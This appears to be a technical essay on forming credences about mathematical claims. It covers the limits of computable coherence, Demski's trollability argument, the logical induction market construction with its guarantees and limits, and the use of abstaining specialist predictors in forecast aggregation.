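Joint averaging is fair to J in the sense that the reasoner's current credence in J equals the average of the credences they would have after computing the digit, weighted by how likely they now think each result is. So they cannot expect the computation to raise or lower their credence in J. This fairness is relative to the reasoner's own credences about the mathematics. Treating all eight possible outputs of C's program as equally likely halves the credence in C, as before. But if somebody has shown that the program prints the same digit forever, and either digit seems equally likely, C gets a likelihood of 1/2 and gains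 credence relative to B. We have replaced the missing likelihood with a credence about a program, so we still need a way to form good credences about programs.

### No algorithm can supply them all

Assigning credences to a handful of sentences causes no difficulty, but a general method needs a credence for any statement about what any program does. The language of arithmetic can express all of these statements using addition, multiplication, "for every number" and "there is a number". *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far credences over such a language can be both coherent and computable.

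No program can carry out the most ambitious option, which is to give credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, and to be uncertain only about the empirical world. This follows from a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Give every sentence a code number, and suppose that some formula of arithmetic holds for the codes of true sentences and for no others. A standard construction then produces a sentence L that is true exactly when the formula fails for L's own code. But the formula fails for L's code exactly when L is false, so L is true exactly when it is false, which is impossible. Hence there is no such formula. If the credences could be defined in arithmetic, "has credence 1" would be one. As Mercier and colleagues point out, the credences are therefore not definable in arithmetic, and so not computable, because arithmetic can define anything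 a program computes.

A more modest approach gives credence 1 only to what follows from the standard axioms, known as Peano arithmetic, and requires credences to add up for sentences the axioms prove incompatible. Whether this helps depends on a natural-looking rule called Gaifman's condition, which requires the credence that every number has some property to be the limit, as $n$ grows, of the credence that the first $n$ numbers all have it. If a program can check the property for each number and every number has it, the axioms prove this for each number separately, so the credence for the first $n$ is always 1 and the limit is 1. A single counterexample makes the limit 0. Mercier and colleagues build on such cases to prove that every true sentence of arithmetic gets credence 1 and every false one 0, which brings back Tarski's problem.

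Without Gaifman's condition, they can construct coherent credences that an algorithm's successive guesses approach in the limit. But they write that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile", because nobody can ever tell how far off the current guess is.

They also prove that no algorithm can do better. Suppose a program could compute coherent credences to any desired accuracy. A program could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far has a positive joint credence. The accepted sentences would form a consistent theory that contains the axioms and decides every question of arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can produce such a theory.

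Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that real agents have no obligation to satisfy a norm that no computable agent can satisfy. That seems right, and it would excuse bounded reasoners from full coherence about arithmetic, but they would still need another standard to aim for.

### Misled by true theorems

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that trying to improve computable but somewhat incoherent credences by updating on each theorem as somebody proves it can go badly wrong. The simplest version of the argument is mainly Garrabrant's. Suppose the credences are computable, obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and give no theorem a credence of zero. Let $x$ be any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

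1. There is a theorem $t$ whose credence, on the supposition that $x$ is true, is at most one half. Otherwise every theorem would get more than one half on that supposition, and every sentence the axioms refute would get less. Computing the credences would then be a way to sort theorems from refutable sentences that always gave an answer, and logicians have proved that there is none.
2. Because $t$ is a theorem, "if $x$, then $t$" is a theorem too.
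3. Updating on "if $x$, then $t$" eliminates the cases where $x$ is true and $t$ is false, which hold at least half of $x$'s credence. It eliminates no cases where $x$ is false, because the conditional is automatically true in all of them.

So the odds on $x$ fall by at least half. A credence that starts at 1/2 drops to 1/3 or lower, then to 1/5, then to 1/9, and after ten such theorems it is below one in a thousand. Doing the same with the negation of $x$ drives the credence back up. As long as nobody has proved or refuted $x$, someone who chooses which theorems to show the reasoner can move the credence up and down as often as they like, using only true statements. Demski later sketched a result in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* suggesting that this is fairly easy, since the theorems need not cut the odds by as much as half each time.

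Each update looks sensible by itself. Demski compares it to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to prove that a ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Some people trust the axiom less after hearing this. The harm comes from selection, because the reasoner hears "if $x$, then $t$" but not "if not $x$, then $t$", which is also a theorem and would have lowered the reasoner's credence in not-$x$. Demski worries less about hostile informants than about reasoners who mislead themselves by searching for proofs in an unlucky order. Credence in a scientific hypothesis could swing for years in this way while the data stayed the same.

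Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that limits the swings. The reasoner imagines that nature announces sentences one at a time, drawing each at random from a fixed distribution and skipping any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". When a proof arrives, the reasoner updates on the fact that this sentence came next, which is more information than the fact that it is true. Since $x$ could always be the next announcement, the credence in $x$ cannot fall below the fixed probability of drawing it until something rules it out. A similar ceiling limits how far the credence can rise. The credences also converge to a limit that depends on which sentences nature eventually announces but not on their order.

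Most sentences get little protection. The drawing probabilities add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a floor of 1% or more. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* made this objection, adding that arithmetic contains infinite families of sentences that are essentially alike, so it's unnatural to protect a few members and not the rest. The reasoner also never notices the selection, and after a thousand slanted theorems it still expects the next one to be drawn at random.

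### What a sure loss proves

The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. Incoherent credences expose their owner to such bets and are therefore, according to the argument, irrational.

Applied to mathematics, this argument would make every mathematician with an open mind about a conjecture irrational. Someone with credence 0.6 in a theorem will sell, for 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if the theorem is true. Anyone who has the proof can buy the ticket and make a certain 40p. Demski and Garrabrant observe that only a reasoner who knows all the consequences of its beliefs is safe from every such bet, since any other reasoner can be exploited by someone who has worked out more of the consequences. It is more natural to say that the seller lost because the buyer knew more, as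 when someone bets on a race against a person who already knows the result.

The swings are harder to excuse because an opponent can exploit them. Suppose an opponent pushes the credence in $x$ down to 1/9, buys a £1 ticket on $x$ for 11p, pushes the credence up to 8/9 and sells the ticket back for 89p. The opponent has made 78p without knowing whether $x$ is true, and can repeat the trade. Nobody can guard against every opponent with a better computer, but a good method ought to prevent losses that come from a repeating pattern in the reasoner's own credences.

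Richard Pettigrew builds on Hacking's idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2021), which Lopez-Wild calls a compelling response to the worry about omniscience. Pettigrew judges a person's credences only against the possibilities that the person has not yet ruled out by reasoning. A set of bets then shows that the person is irrational only if it loses in all of those possibilities, in which case they could have foreseen the loss using the logic they already had. When the person proves a theorem, they rule out some of the possibilities and update on what remains. Omniscience remains a standard for ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. This account deals well with the seller of the 60p ticket but not with the swings, because every step that produced them was a correct use of Bayes' rule.

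A theory that allows for logical ignorance must still count some credences as irrational, and Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why this is difficult. In their example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, and Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look, but standard decision theory implies that he shouldn't, because it treats him as already certain of the answer and looking takes a little effort. Yet Watson would be irrational to think "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". So one would like to require people to give B at least as much credence as A whenever A obviously entails B, without requiring the same for unobvious entailments. No single set of credences can meet the first requirement while violating the second, because a long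 proof is a chain of obvious steps. If credence never falls from one step to the next, the last line must have at least as much credence as the first, even when the first doesn't obviously entail the last.

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give a person several sets of credences, each coherent and each for use in different circumstances. They describe two people stuck on a crossword entry, four blanks followed by M and T. Both can spell "dreamt" and would recognize it as a word ending in those letters, but only one can use that information to fill in the blanks. A person should act on the credences that go with their current situation. As their attention moves along a proof, each obvious step becomes available in turn. Elga and Rayo also apply expected utility to the choice of what to think about next.

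Fragmentation explains how Watson can be sensible without being omniscient. But coherence within a fragment barely constrains how likely he should think each possible answer is before he looks, and Garber's account had the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant suggest weakening the Dutch book standard to count only bets based on what someone could quickly compute, which is one of the ideas behind logical induction.

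## Logical induction: credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned that suggestion into a precise standard and gave an algorithm that meets it. It treats credences as the prices at which a reasoner must buy and sell bets on mathematical statements, and requires that no fast betting program can make unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount. Someone who has a proof of a theorem can still make 40p by buying a £1 bet on it for 60p, but no fast program can keep making such gains forever.

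### The market and its traders

Time is divided into days, and the reasoner has more computing time each day. A deductive process supplies a growing list of proved sentences. In a simple example, the list for day $n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is reliable but slow, so the reasoner must form sensible credences before the proofs arrive.

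On day $n$ the reasoner posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$. A share in $\phi$ is worth £1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75p expresses a credence of 0.75. The reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at the posted price.

A trader is a program that issues orders each day. Its orders may depend on current and all earlier prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficient if it computes its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

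The deductive process never settles some sentences, so we need a way to value shares in them. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and assigns true to every sentence on that day's list. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, but the reasoner does not yet know which. As in Hacking's account, what counts as possible depends on what the reasoner has found out so far.

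In any given world a trader has a definite net worth, which is its cash plus £1 or nothing for each share. Let $T_i$ be its trades on day $i$ and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ the set of worlds that are plausible on day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the set of all its plausible net worths,

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\},$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a computable market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

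If a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50p forever, a trader can buy one share a day. Until the sentence is proved, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader may be down 50p for every share it has bought. Once it is proved, every share is worth £1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains another 50p a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. Ten shares in A at 20p and ten in B at 30p cost £5. Once "A or B" is proved, they are worth at least £10 in every plausible world.

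The criterion also rules out the endless swings described in the previous section. A trader can profit from them without ever holding more than one share, so a logical inductor's price for any sentence must converge. Since Garrabrant and colleagues show how to build a logical inductor for every computable deductive process, this holds even if the theorems arrive in an order chosen to mislead.

### How the algorithm sets prices

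The algorithm works out what the traders would do at each possible set of prices, then picks prices at which they can win almost nothing.

The algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No general test can determine whether a program runs in polynomial time, so it lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. Every efficient trader appears on this list. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, so only finitely many traders are active on any given day.

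Some of these traders would risk any amount, and their losses could offset another trader's gains. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with loss limits of £1, £2, £3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could push its total losses past its limit in some plausible world. By definition, a trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so its copy with a high enough limit trades exactly as the original does.

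The algorithm then adds all the copies together into a single trading firm, multiplying the orders of trader $k$'s copy with limit $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$. Between them, the copies can lose at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b}=2$$

pounds. If any copy can get rich without limit, then so can the firm, because it holds a fixed fraction of that copy's gains and the rest of the firm can lose no more than £2. Prices that the firm cannot exploit are therefore safe from every efficient trader.

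To find such prices, consider a rule that takes any set of prices $V$ and adjusts each one by the number of shares $T(V)[\phi]$ that the firm would buy at those prices (a negative number if it would sell):

$$V(\phi)\;\longmapsto\;\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi)+T(V)[\phi])\big)$$

Because orders depend continuously on prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for the full £1, or sells it for nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. For example, if the firm buys $2(0.7-V)$ shares in a single sentence, the rule turns $V$ into $1.4-V$. The only price this leaves unchanged is 0.7, where the firm does not trade.

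The theorem shows only that such prices exist, so on day $n$ the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ pounds in any world. The firm's gains over all days therefore total at most £1.

Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50p". If traders could buy at any price below 50p and sell at any other, they would make money at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must stop trading at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences, one for each day, tend to 50p.

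### Buying underpriced theorems

Suppose a slow program $F$ outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Let sentence $n$ be "$F(n)$ is 0, 1 or 2". It takes a moment to write down, but the deductive process proves it only on day $2^n$, when the run finishes. A reasoner who prices every unproved sentence of this form at 50p is open to the following trader. Whenever it has no unsettled share, it buys one share in today's sentence if the price is below 90p, and then waits for the proof. (To keep its orders continuous, it tapers its purchases as the price approaches 90p.)

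The trader buys on days 1, 2, 4 and 16, and by day 65,536 it has made £2. Its next payment comes on day $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. Still, there is no limit to its profits, and it never risks more than £1. The same would be true if the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ fell below 90p only now and then, as long as this kept happening. So in a logical inductor that price must stay above 90p from some day on. The argument works equally well for 99p or any other price below £1, which gives a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If a fast program can list the theorems $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, then

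$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to 1.$$

For large enough $n$, the price of sentence $n$ is therefore close to £1 by day $n$, even though its proof arrives only on day $2^n$.

Other traders would act sooner. One of them could always stake all its money on the unproved sentence that the process will prove next. At 50p a share, its money doubles with each proof, so £1 becomes £65,536 after 16 proofs, by day 65,536. As a copy's winnings grow, its loss limit allows larger orders, so successful traders increasingly determine the prices at which the firm stops buying.

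Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the collaboration between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and Hardy checked them. After enough formulas turned out to be right, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

Credence in the general law "$F(n)$ is 0, 1 or 2 for every $n$" does not tend to 1, because the axioms do not prove it. Logical inductors therefore violate Gaifman's condition, as any computable method must if its credences become coherent in the limit.

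The same kind of argument applies to relations between sentences. Exactly one of "$F(n)=0$", "$F(n)=1$" and "$F(n)=2$" is true. If the three prices add up to 90p, a trader can buy one share of each and be sure of eventually receiving £1. The three prices on day $n$ must therefore add up to nearly £1 for large $n$, even if nobody can tell which sentence is true.

### When no fast pattern exists

Often no fast program can tell which sentences in a series are true. A reasoner can then do no better than match the overall frequency of true sentences, and a logical inductor learns to do this. We can pick out part of a series by giving each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. The series is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to $p$ for every choice of weights that a fast program could make, even one that uses the market's prices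 (continuously, as traders do). If a fast program can list such a series and the axioms settle each sentence in it, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to p$.

A group that included Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen had already devised a test of this ability, the Benford test. It uses sentences of the form "the first digit of this number is 1", where the numbers are powers of three too large to write out. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below $\log_{10}2\approx0.301$. For the sequence of all powers of three (3, 9, 27, 81 and so on), these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of the powers begin with 1. Nobody has proved that the frequency is the same for the sparse powers in the test, but it is the natural guess.

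A reasoner that treated the nine possible first digits as equally likely would charge 11.1p for each of these sentences, and a trader that bought them all would gain 19p a share on average. If the reasoner charged 50p, a trader that sold them all would gain almost 20p a share on average. A price near 30.1p is the only one that leaves no profit in either buying or selling, unless some fast rule picks out the powers that begin with 1.

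Logical induction helps with hypothesis C from the first section, whose program nobody could run. Treating the program's output as coin tosses seemed arbitrary there. For a logical inductor, a credence of 1/2 is right in the long run exactly when no fast method can predict the output.

When many sentences depend on the same uncomputed fact, even the right credences can look badly mistaken. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a series of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block are true if some remote digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot compute the digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But if a block of a billion is true, the reasoner's credence will have been too low a billion times in a row. The theorem above does not apply here because the proportion of true sentences never settles. A stronger version does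 apply, and it implies that the prices tend to 50p here too. It uses only weights spread so thinly that the process can settle one sentence before the next one counts for much.

### Trusting later credences

Suppose a trader could foresee that a sentence now priced at 30p would cost 50p on average next month. It could buy now, sell then, and do the same with the next such sentence. A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot keep moving in ways that a fast program could predict. If $f(n)$ is a later day and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the reasoner's expectation on day $n$, then

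$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\approx\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big],$$

and the difference shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Averaging over the uncomputed digit of pi gave the credence in J the same property.

A logical inductor also defers to its later credences. On the supposition that it will later give a sentence a credence above 0.95, it already gives the sentence at least about 0.95. This rule needs exceptions for sentences about the later price itself. One example is "my price for this sentence on that day will be below 50p". On the supposition that the price will be 50p or more, the sentence is false and should get a credence of zero, but deference would require at least about 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by blurring the condition slightly, so that it never depends on the exact later price.

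### Prices in the limit

Each sentence's price converges to a limit, and the limiting prices are coherent. Theorems get a price of 1, sentences that the axioms refute get 0, and the prices of all other sentences obey the laws of probability. As with the computable guesses in the previous section, nobody can tell how far the current prices are from their limits. Logical inductors improve on a method that waits for proofs because their prices reflect patterns before proofs are found.

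The limiting price is above zero for every sentence that the axioms do not refute. If the price of such a sentence fell towards zero, a trader starting with £1 could exploit the market. It would spend up to 50p on a share when the price dropped below 50p, up to 25p on another when it dropped below 25p, and so on. It would never spend more than £1 in total, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Because the axioms do not refute the sentence, there is a plausible world where it is true and all those shares pay out.

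So a hypothesis like G, the one about the pseudorandom generator, keeps some credence until someone can test it. Even if a logical inductor prices a sentence at zero one day, it can raise the price later, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

Garrabrant and colleagues also compare the limiting prices with the universal semimeasure $M$, the mixture over all programs that Solomonoff induction uses. They add symbols to the language for a sequence of digits that the axioms do not mention. For any string of digits $x$, the limiting price of the claim that the sequence begins with $x$ satisfies

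$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)\ge C\,M(x)$$

for some constant $C>0$ that does not depend on $x$. The log loss of the limiting prices therefore exceeds that of Solomonoff's mixture by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence. The reverse is false. For example, the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, and $M$ gives it none. Putnam's argument is no obstacle, because it concerns computable predictors and no algorithm can compute the limiting prices.

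### A slow but true theory

So far the market has covered only mathematical claims. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the deductive process could also report observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, so that one market would handle both mathematical and empirical uncertainty. They leave the details to later work, but the idea is developed enough to examine how the market would treat a hypothesis that takes a lot of computation to evaluate.

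C would be one of the sentences with a price. The price of data $D$ on the supposition that C is true is

$$\mathbb{P}_n(D\mid C)=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(D\wedge C)}{\mathbb{P}_n(C)},$$

which can stand in for the missing likelihood. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices are themselves a logical inductor for the axioms with C added. With C as an axiom, each digit that its program prints becomes a theorem about what the machine prints, so the results on patterns and frequencies apply. If the program in fact repeats one digit forever, the conditional prices eventually reflect this, even if nobody ever finishes running it. Early on they may be absurd, though. In one example the reasoner has not yet learned how "and" works for two sentences, and prices their conjunction at 12p and one of them at 1p. The conditional probability would be 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap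 it at 100%.

Traders can also use C. A program that takes exponential time cannot itself be an efficient trader, but an efficient trader can bet on those of its consequences that take little computation to derive. In 1747, such a trader could have used the first approximation to Newton's law to bet on the drift of the Moon's nodes, where the approximation works well, without betting on the apogee.

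A trader can also wait for a calculation to finish. It could run C's program a little further each day and place no orders until the first digit appeared, losing nothing while it waited, whereas the speed prior penalized C from the start. A trader that searches for the generator's seed can also wait without losing anything. The search takes as long as ever, but once it succeeds, the trader can buy correct predictions of the coming bits at 50p each.

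A theory can't influence the market's predictions if its own always come too late. Suppose the time needed to calculate them doubles with every observation and there are no shortcuts. The machine will have printed the thousandth digit long before the trader can work out what the theory predicts for it. The price will already be £1 or nothing, so the trader loses no money by waiting but can't make a profit either. Ignoring the theory seems right for prediction, since nobody could have used it in time, but it also gets no credit if the late calculations turn out to match a thousand old observations.

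A trader that holds back can also lose ground to other traders. The firm gains almost nothing overall, so one trader's winnings have to come from other traders' losses. A trader that stays out keeps its stake, so it falls behind the winners and moves ahead of the losers. With the machine that printed three ones, a trader waiting for C's program would fall behind one that bet on A and move ahead of one that bet on B. Leaving C's credence at 0.10 had the same effect in the first section, and the same objection applies here.

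### Traders and scientific theories

In some ways, traders resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses do. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every possible observation, but a trader can limit its bets to some subjects, just as plate tectonics doesn't have to predict the tides. New traders join the market over time, as new theories join science, and several can be right at once about different subjects. One might therefore hope to measure how true a theory is by how much money its traders make.

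Old evidence is one obstacle. By November 1915, a share in Mercury's 43 arcseconds would already have cost £1, so a trader built on general relativity could not have profited from it. The trader would have had to wait for new evidence, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919. Solomonoff induction treats old and new data alike. It can do this without favouring hypotheses that have the data written into them, because those hypotheses need longer programs, which get lower priors. Scientists do something in between. They gave Einstein considerable credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, but they give less to a theory adjusted to fit known data.

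Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to this problem. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in data it already has, but it finds new theories by going through all possible traders in turn. A trader could still make some use of old evidence by detecting that theories which explain an old anomaly without adjustment usually go on to predict well, then buying the next such theory's untested predictions while their prices are low. The old evidence would then count in the new theory's favor because similar theories have predicted well.

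The other obstacle is that a trader's wealth is a poor measure of truth, so it cannot serve as a credence the way a price can. If ten traders share one correct theory, they have to divide its profits. A trader that agrees with the market makes nothing, however accurate it is, while one with a single good idea that everyone else missed can get rich. Some traders profit without any theory, by noticing that a sentence and its double negation have different prices, then buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The traders' initial stakes are also arbitrary, because the proof works for any computable list of efficient traders in any order.

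### Limits of the guarantees

Nearly all of these theorems describe the limit as the number of days goes to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. One could set every price to zero on day 23, or for the first million years. By comparison, the bound on a Bayesian mixture's log loss holds from the first observation.

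The theorems about learning patterns also concern endless series of questions. This matters for a proposal in Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) about programs that decide whether to cooperate with another program by reading its code and searching for a proof that it will cooperate in return. Within a given budget, the search either finds a proof or doesn't, and Levine suggests that logical induction could give such a program graded confidence in the meantime. The theorems support this for a long series of opponents that a fast program could list, but they do not show that the price on any particular day is sensible for a single unfamiliar opponent.

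No program can calculate, for every theorem, a bound on how long its price takes to settle near £1. Suppose a program could name, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of £1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below £1, so for some small enough margin we eventually see the price fall outside that margin after the named day. We could therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, but logicians have proved that no program can do this for every sentence. Useful bounds may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, but *Logical Induction* does not supply any.

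The algorithm is also too slow for practical use. To test one candidate set of prices, it checks the firm's gains under every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. For 100 sentences there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and it may have to test a vast number of candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend logical inductors to be used in practice. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run either. Its basic idea of weighting many predictors by simplicity and success is nonetheless common in statistics and machine learning. They leave open whether a version with very simple traders and approximate prices would work well in a limited field.

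Even in principle, a reasoner has to be slower than the traders that cannot exploit it. Suppose a program could compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. An efficient trader could run that program to find today's price for the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50p". If the price is below 50p, the sentence is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells one. Continuity does not prevent this, because the trader works out the price for itself and orders a fixed number of shares. It makes at least 50p each time, and by keeping only one bet open at once it never risks more than £1. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the prices cannot have come from a logical inductor.

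It follows that every polynomial-time reasoner fails the criterion, so the criterion does not rank the methods someone can actually run. The best reply is to weaken the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the construction works equally well with traders limited to linear time, for example, and gives a faster inductor that misses more patterns. A reasoner can then sensibly aim to be safe from traders much slower than itself. But the theory does not determine how much slower they should be, or which patterns a reasoner with a fixed computing budget would lose least by missing.

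Logical induction also gives no guidance on what to compute. Users cannot direct its algorithm to concentrate on one conjecture, or to decide whether running C's program is worth the computation. It has no simple counterpart to Bayes' rule that shows how far one piece of evidence should move one credence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work, that the way their algorithm updates its credences is "not very transparent". The algorithm finds the next day's prices through a search. However, much simpler methods can give hypotheses the same freedom that traders have here to hold back without loss.

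## Hypotheses that may decline to predict

Freund, Schapire and colleagues set out one such method in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997). One of their motivating problems was sorting news articles into categories such as politics, weather and sports. Each word can serve as a hypothesis that predicts an article's category, but there are about 100,000 words, and "ballot" is no help in classifying an article that doesn't contain it. Freund and colleagues therefore let hypotheses abstain, and they call a hypothesis that can abstain a specialist. A specialist is awake in the rounds where it predicts and asleep in the rest.

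### Scoring only the awake rounds

In each round the mixture averages the predictions of the awake hypotheses, weighted as usual. When the outcome arrives, the reasoner multiplies the weight of each awake hypothesis by

$$\frac{\text{the probability the hypothesis gave to the outcome}}{\text{the probability the mixture gave to the outcome}}$$

and leaves the weights of the sleeping hypotheses alone. If every hypothesis is always awake, this is just Bayes' rule.

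The method treats a sleeping hypothesis as if it had made the same prediction as the mixture, so its ratio is 1. Including these assigned predictions in the mixture seems circular but is harmless, because adding an average to the numbers it came from does not change the average. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, call this the "abstention trick" and use it to adapt other ways of combining forecasts.

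The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. The mixture's probability is the weighted average of the awake hypotheses' probabilities, so an update only moves weight around among them. All the weights together therefore always add up to 1, and no single weight can exceed 1. Let $w$ be the prior weight of hypothesis $H$, and $A$ the set of rounds in which it is awake. In round $t$, let $p_t$ be the probability that $H$ gave to the outcome and $m_t$ the probability that the mixture gave to it. The current weight of $H$ is then

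$$w\prod_{t\in A}\frac{p_t}{m_t}\le 1,$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t\in A}\ln\frac{1}{m_t}-\sum_{t\in A}\ln\frac{1}{p_t}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's log loss minus that of $H$, counting only the rounds in which $H$ was awake. If $H$ has a prior weight of 1%, the mixture loses at most 4.6 nats more than $H$ over those rounds (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). Like the ordinary bound for mixtures, this holds for every sequence of outcomes, however long. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) proves a similar bound for many other loss functions.

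Freund and colleagues also compare the mixture with teams of specialists. Suppose there are 1,000 specialists with equal prior weights, and ten of them divide the work so that exactly one of the ten is awake in each round. Their theorem implies that the mixture loses at most $10\ln 100$ nats (about 46) more than someone who knew from the start which ten to use.

### Twenty rounds of waiting

Suppose a slow program $H$ has a prior weight of 0.05, and its rivals between them give probability 0.9 to each of the first 20 outcomes. The reasoner has not finished running $H$. If it fills the gap by treating $H$ as a series of coin tosses, each round multiplies the odds of $H$ against the mixture by 0.5/0.9. After 20 rounds they have shrunk by a factor of

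$$\left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^{20}\approx 0.000008,$$

or to about 8 millionths of what they were. Nothing that $H$ actually predicts has entered this calculation. If $H$ abstains instead, its odds stay at 1 to 19.

Once the calculation finishes, $H$ gives probability 0.99 to one digit in each round from round 21 onwards, while its rivals still give 0.9 to whichever digit occurs. Each correct prediction raises its odds against them by a factor of 1.1, so after 31 correct predictions it has more weight than all of them together. If it had started from the coin-toss score, it would need 155. Each time $H$ gives 0.99 to the wrong digit, its odds fall by a factor of 90. $H$ gains fastest when it is right and its rivals are wrong. If they give only 0.1 to a digit that it correctly predicts, its odds rise almost tenfold.

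The same rule works well for hypothesis G, the pseudorandom generator. Once somebody finds the seed, G's odds relative to a fair coin double with each correctly predicted bit, so even if G starts at one in a million, it reaches even odds after 20 bits.

Abstention keeps an uncomputed hypothesis's odds fixed against the mixture as a whole, so C stays at 0.10. This is a substantive assumption. If the reasoner has some idea of what $H$ might predict, the right multiplier for a round is the average of $p_t/m_t$ over the possibilities, which equals 1 only if the reasoner expects $H$, on average, to have predicted what the mixture did. That is a reasonable default for a program about which the reasoner knows nothing, but a poor one for J, which depended on a remote digit of pi, because the reasoner can list both possible results. Averaging over them raises the odds of J against the mixture of A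 and B by nearly a half after three ones, and abstaining would lose that increase.

### What abstention can hide

A specialist that predicts only when prediction is easy usually gains little weight because, as Chernov and Vovk point out, its loss is compared with the learner's own. If it gives probability 0.99 to an event when the mixture already gives 0.98, its weight grows by about 1% if the event occurs.

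A specialist can still abstain from rounds where it would do badly. One built on the first approximation to Newton's law, like the trader that bet on the Moon's nodes but not on the apogee, would have had an excellent record. This does not harm the mixture's forecasts, because the mixture uses the specialist only where it predicts. But the specialist's weight would be a misleading guide to whether the law is true, because it would not reflect the motion of the apogee, the test that the law seemed to be failing.

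One remedy is to fix the conditions for abstaining in advance. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012) did this in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, using forecasting methods specialized for periods such as winter, summer, working days or public holidays. The calendar determined when each method gave a forecast. On data from Slovakia and France, combining the methods reduced both the average squared error and the number of large errors.

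Another remedy is to use something other than the hypothesis to determine when it predicts. Pfitzner and colleagues wanted to use temperature forecasts that are deliberately too cold or too warm. These are bad on average but can be the best available when the ordinary models fail to predict a cold spell or heatwave, and nobody knows beforehand when that will happen. They trained a separate program to determine when to use each one. The combined forecast then adapted faster and made fewer large errors.

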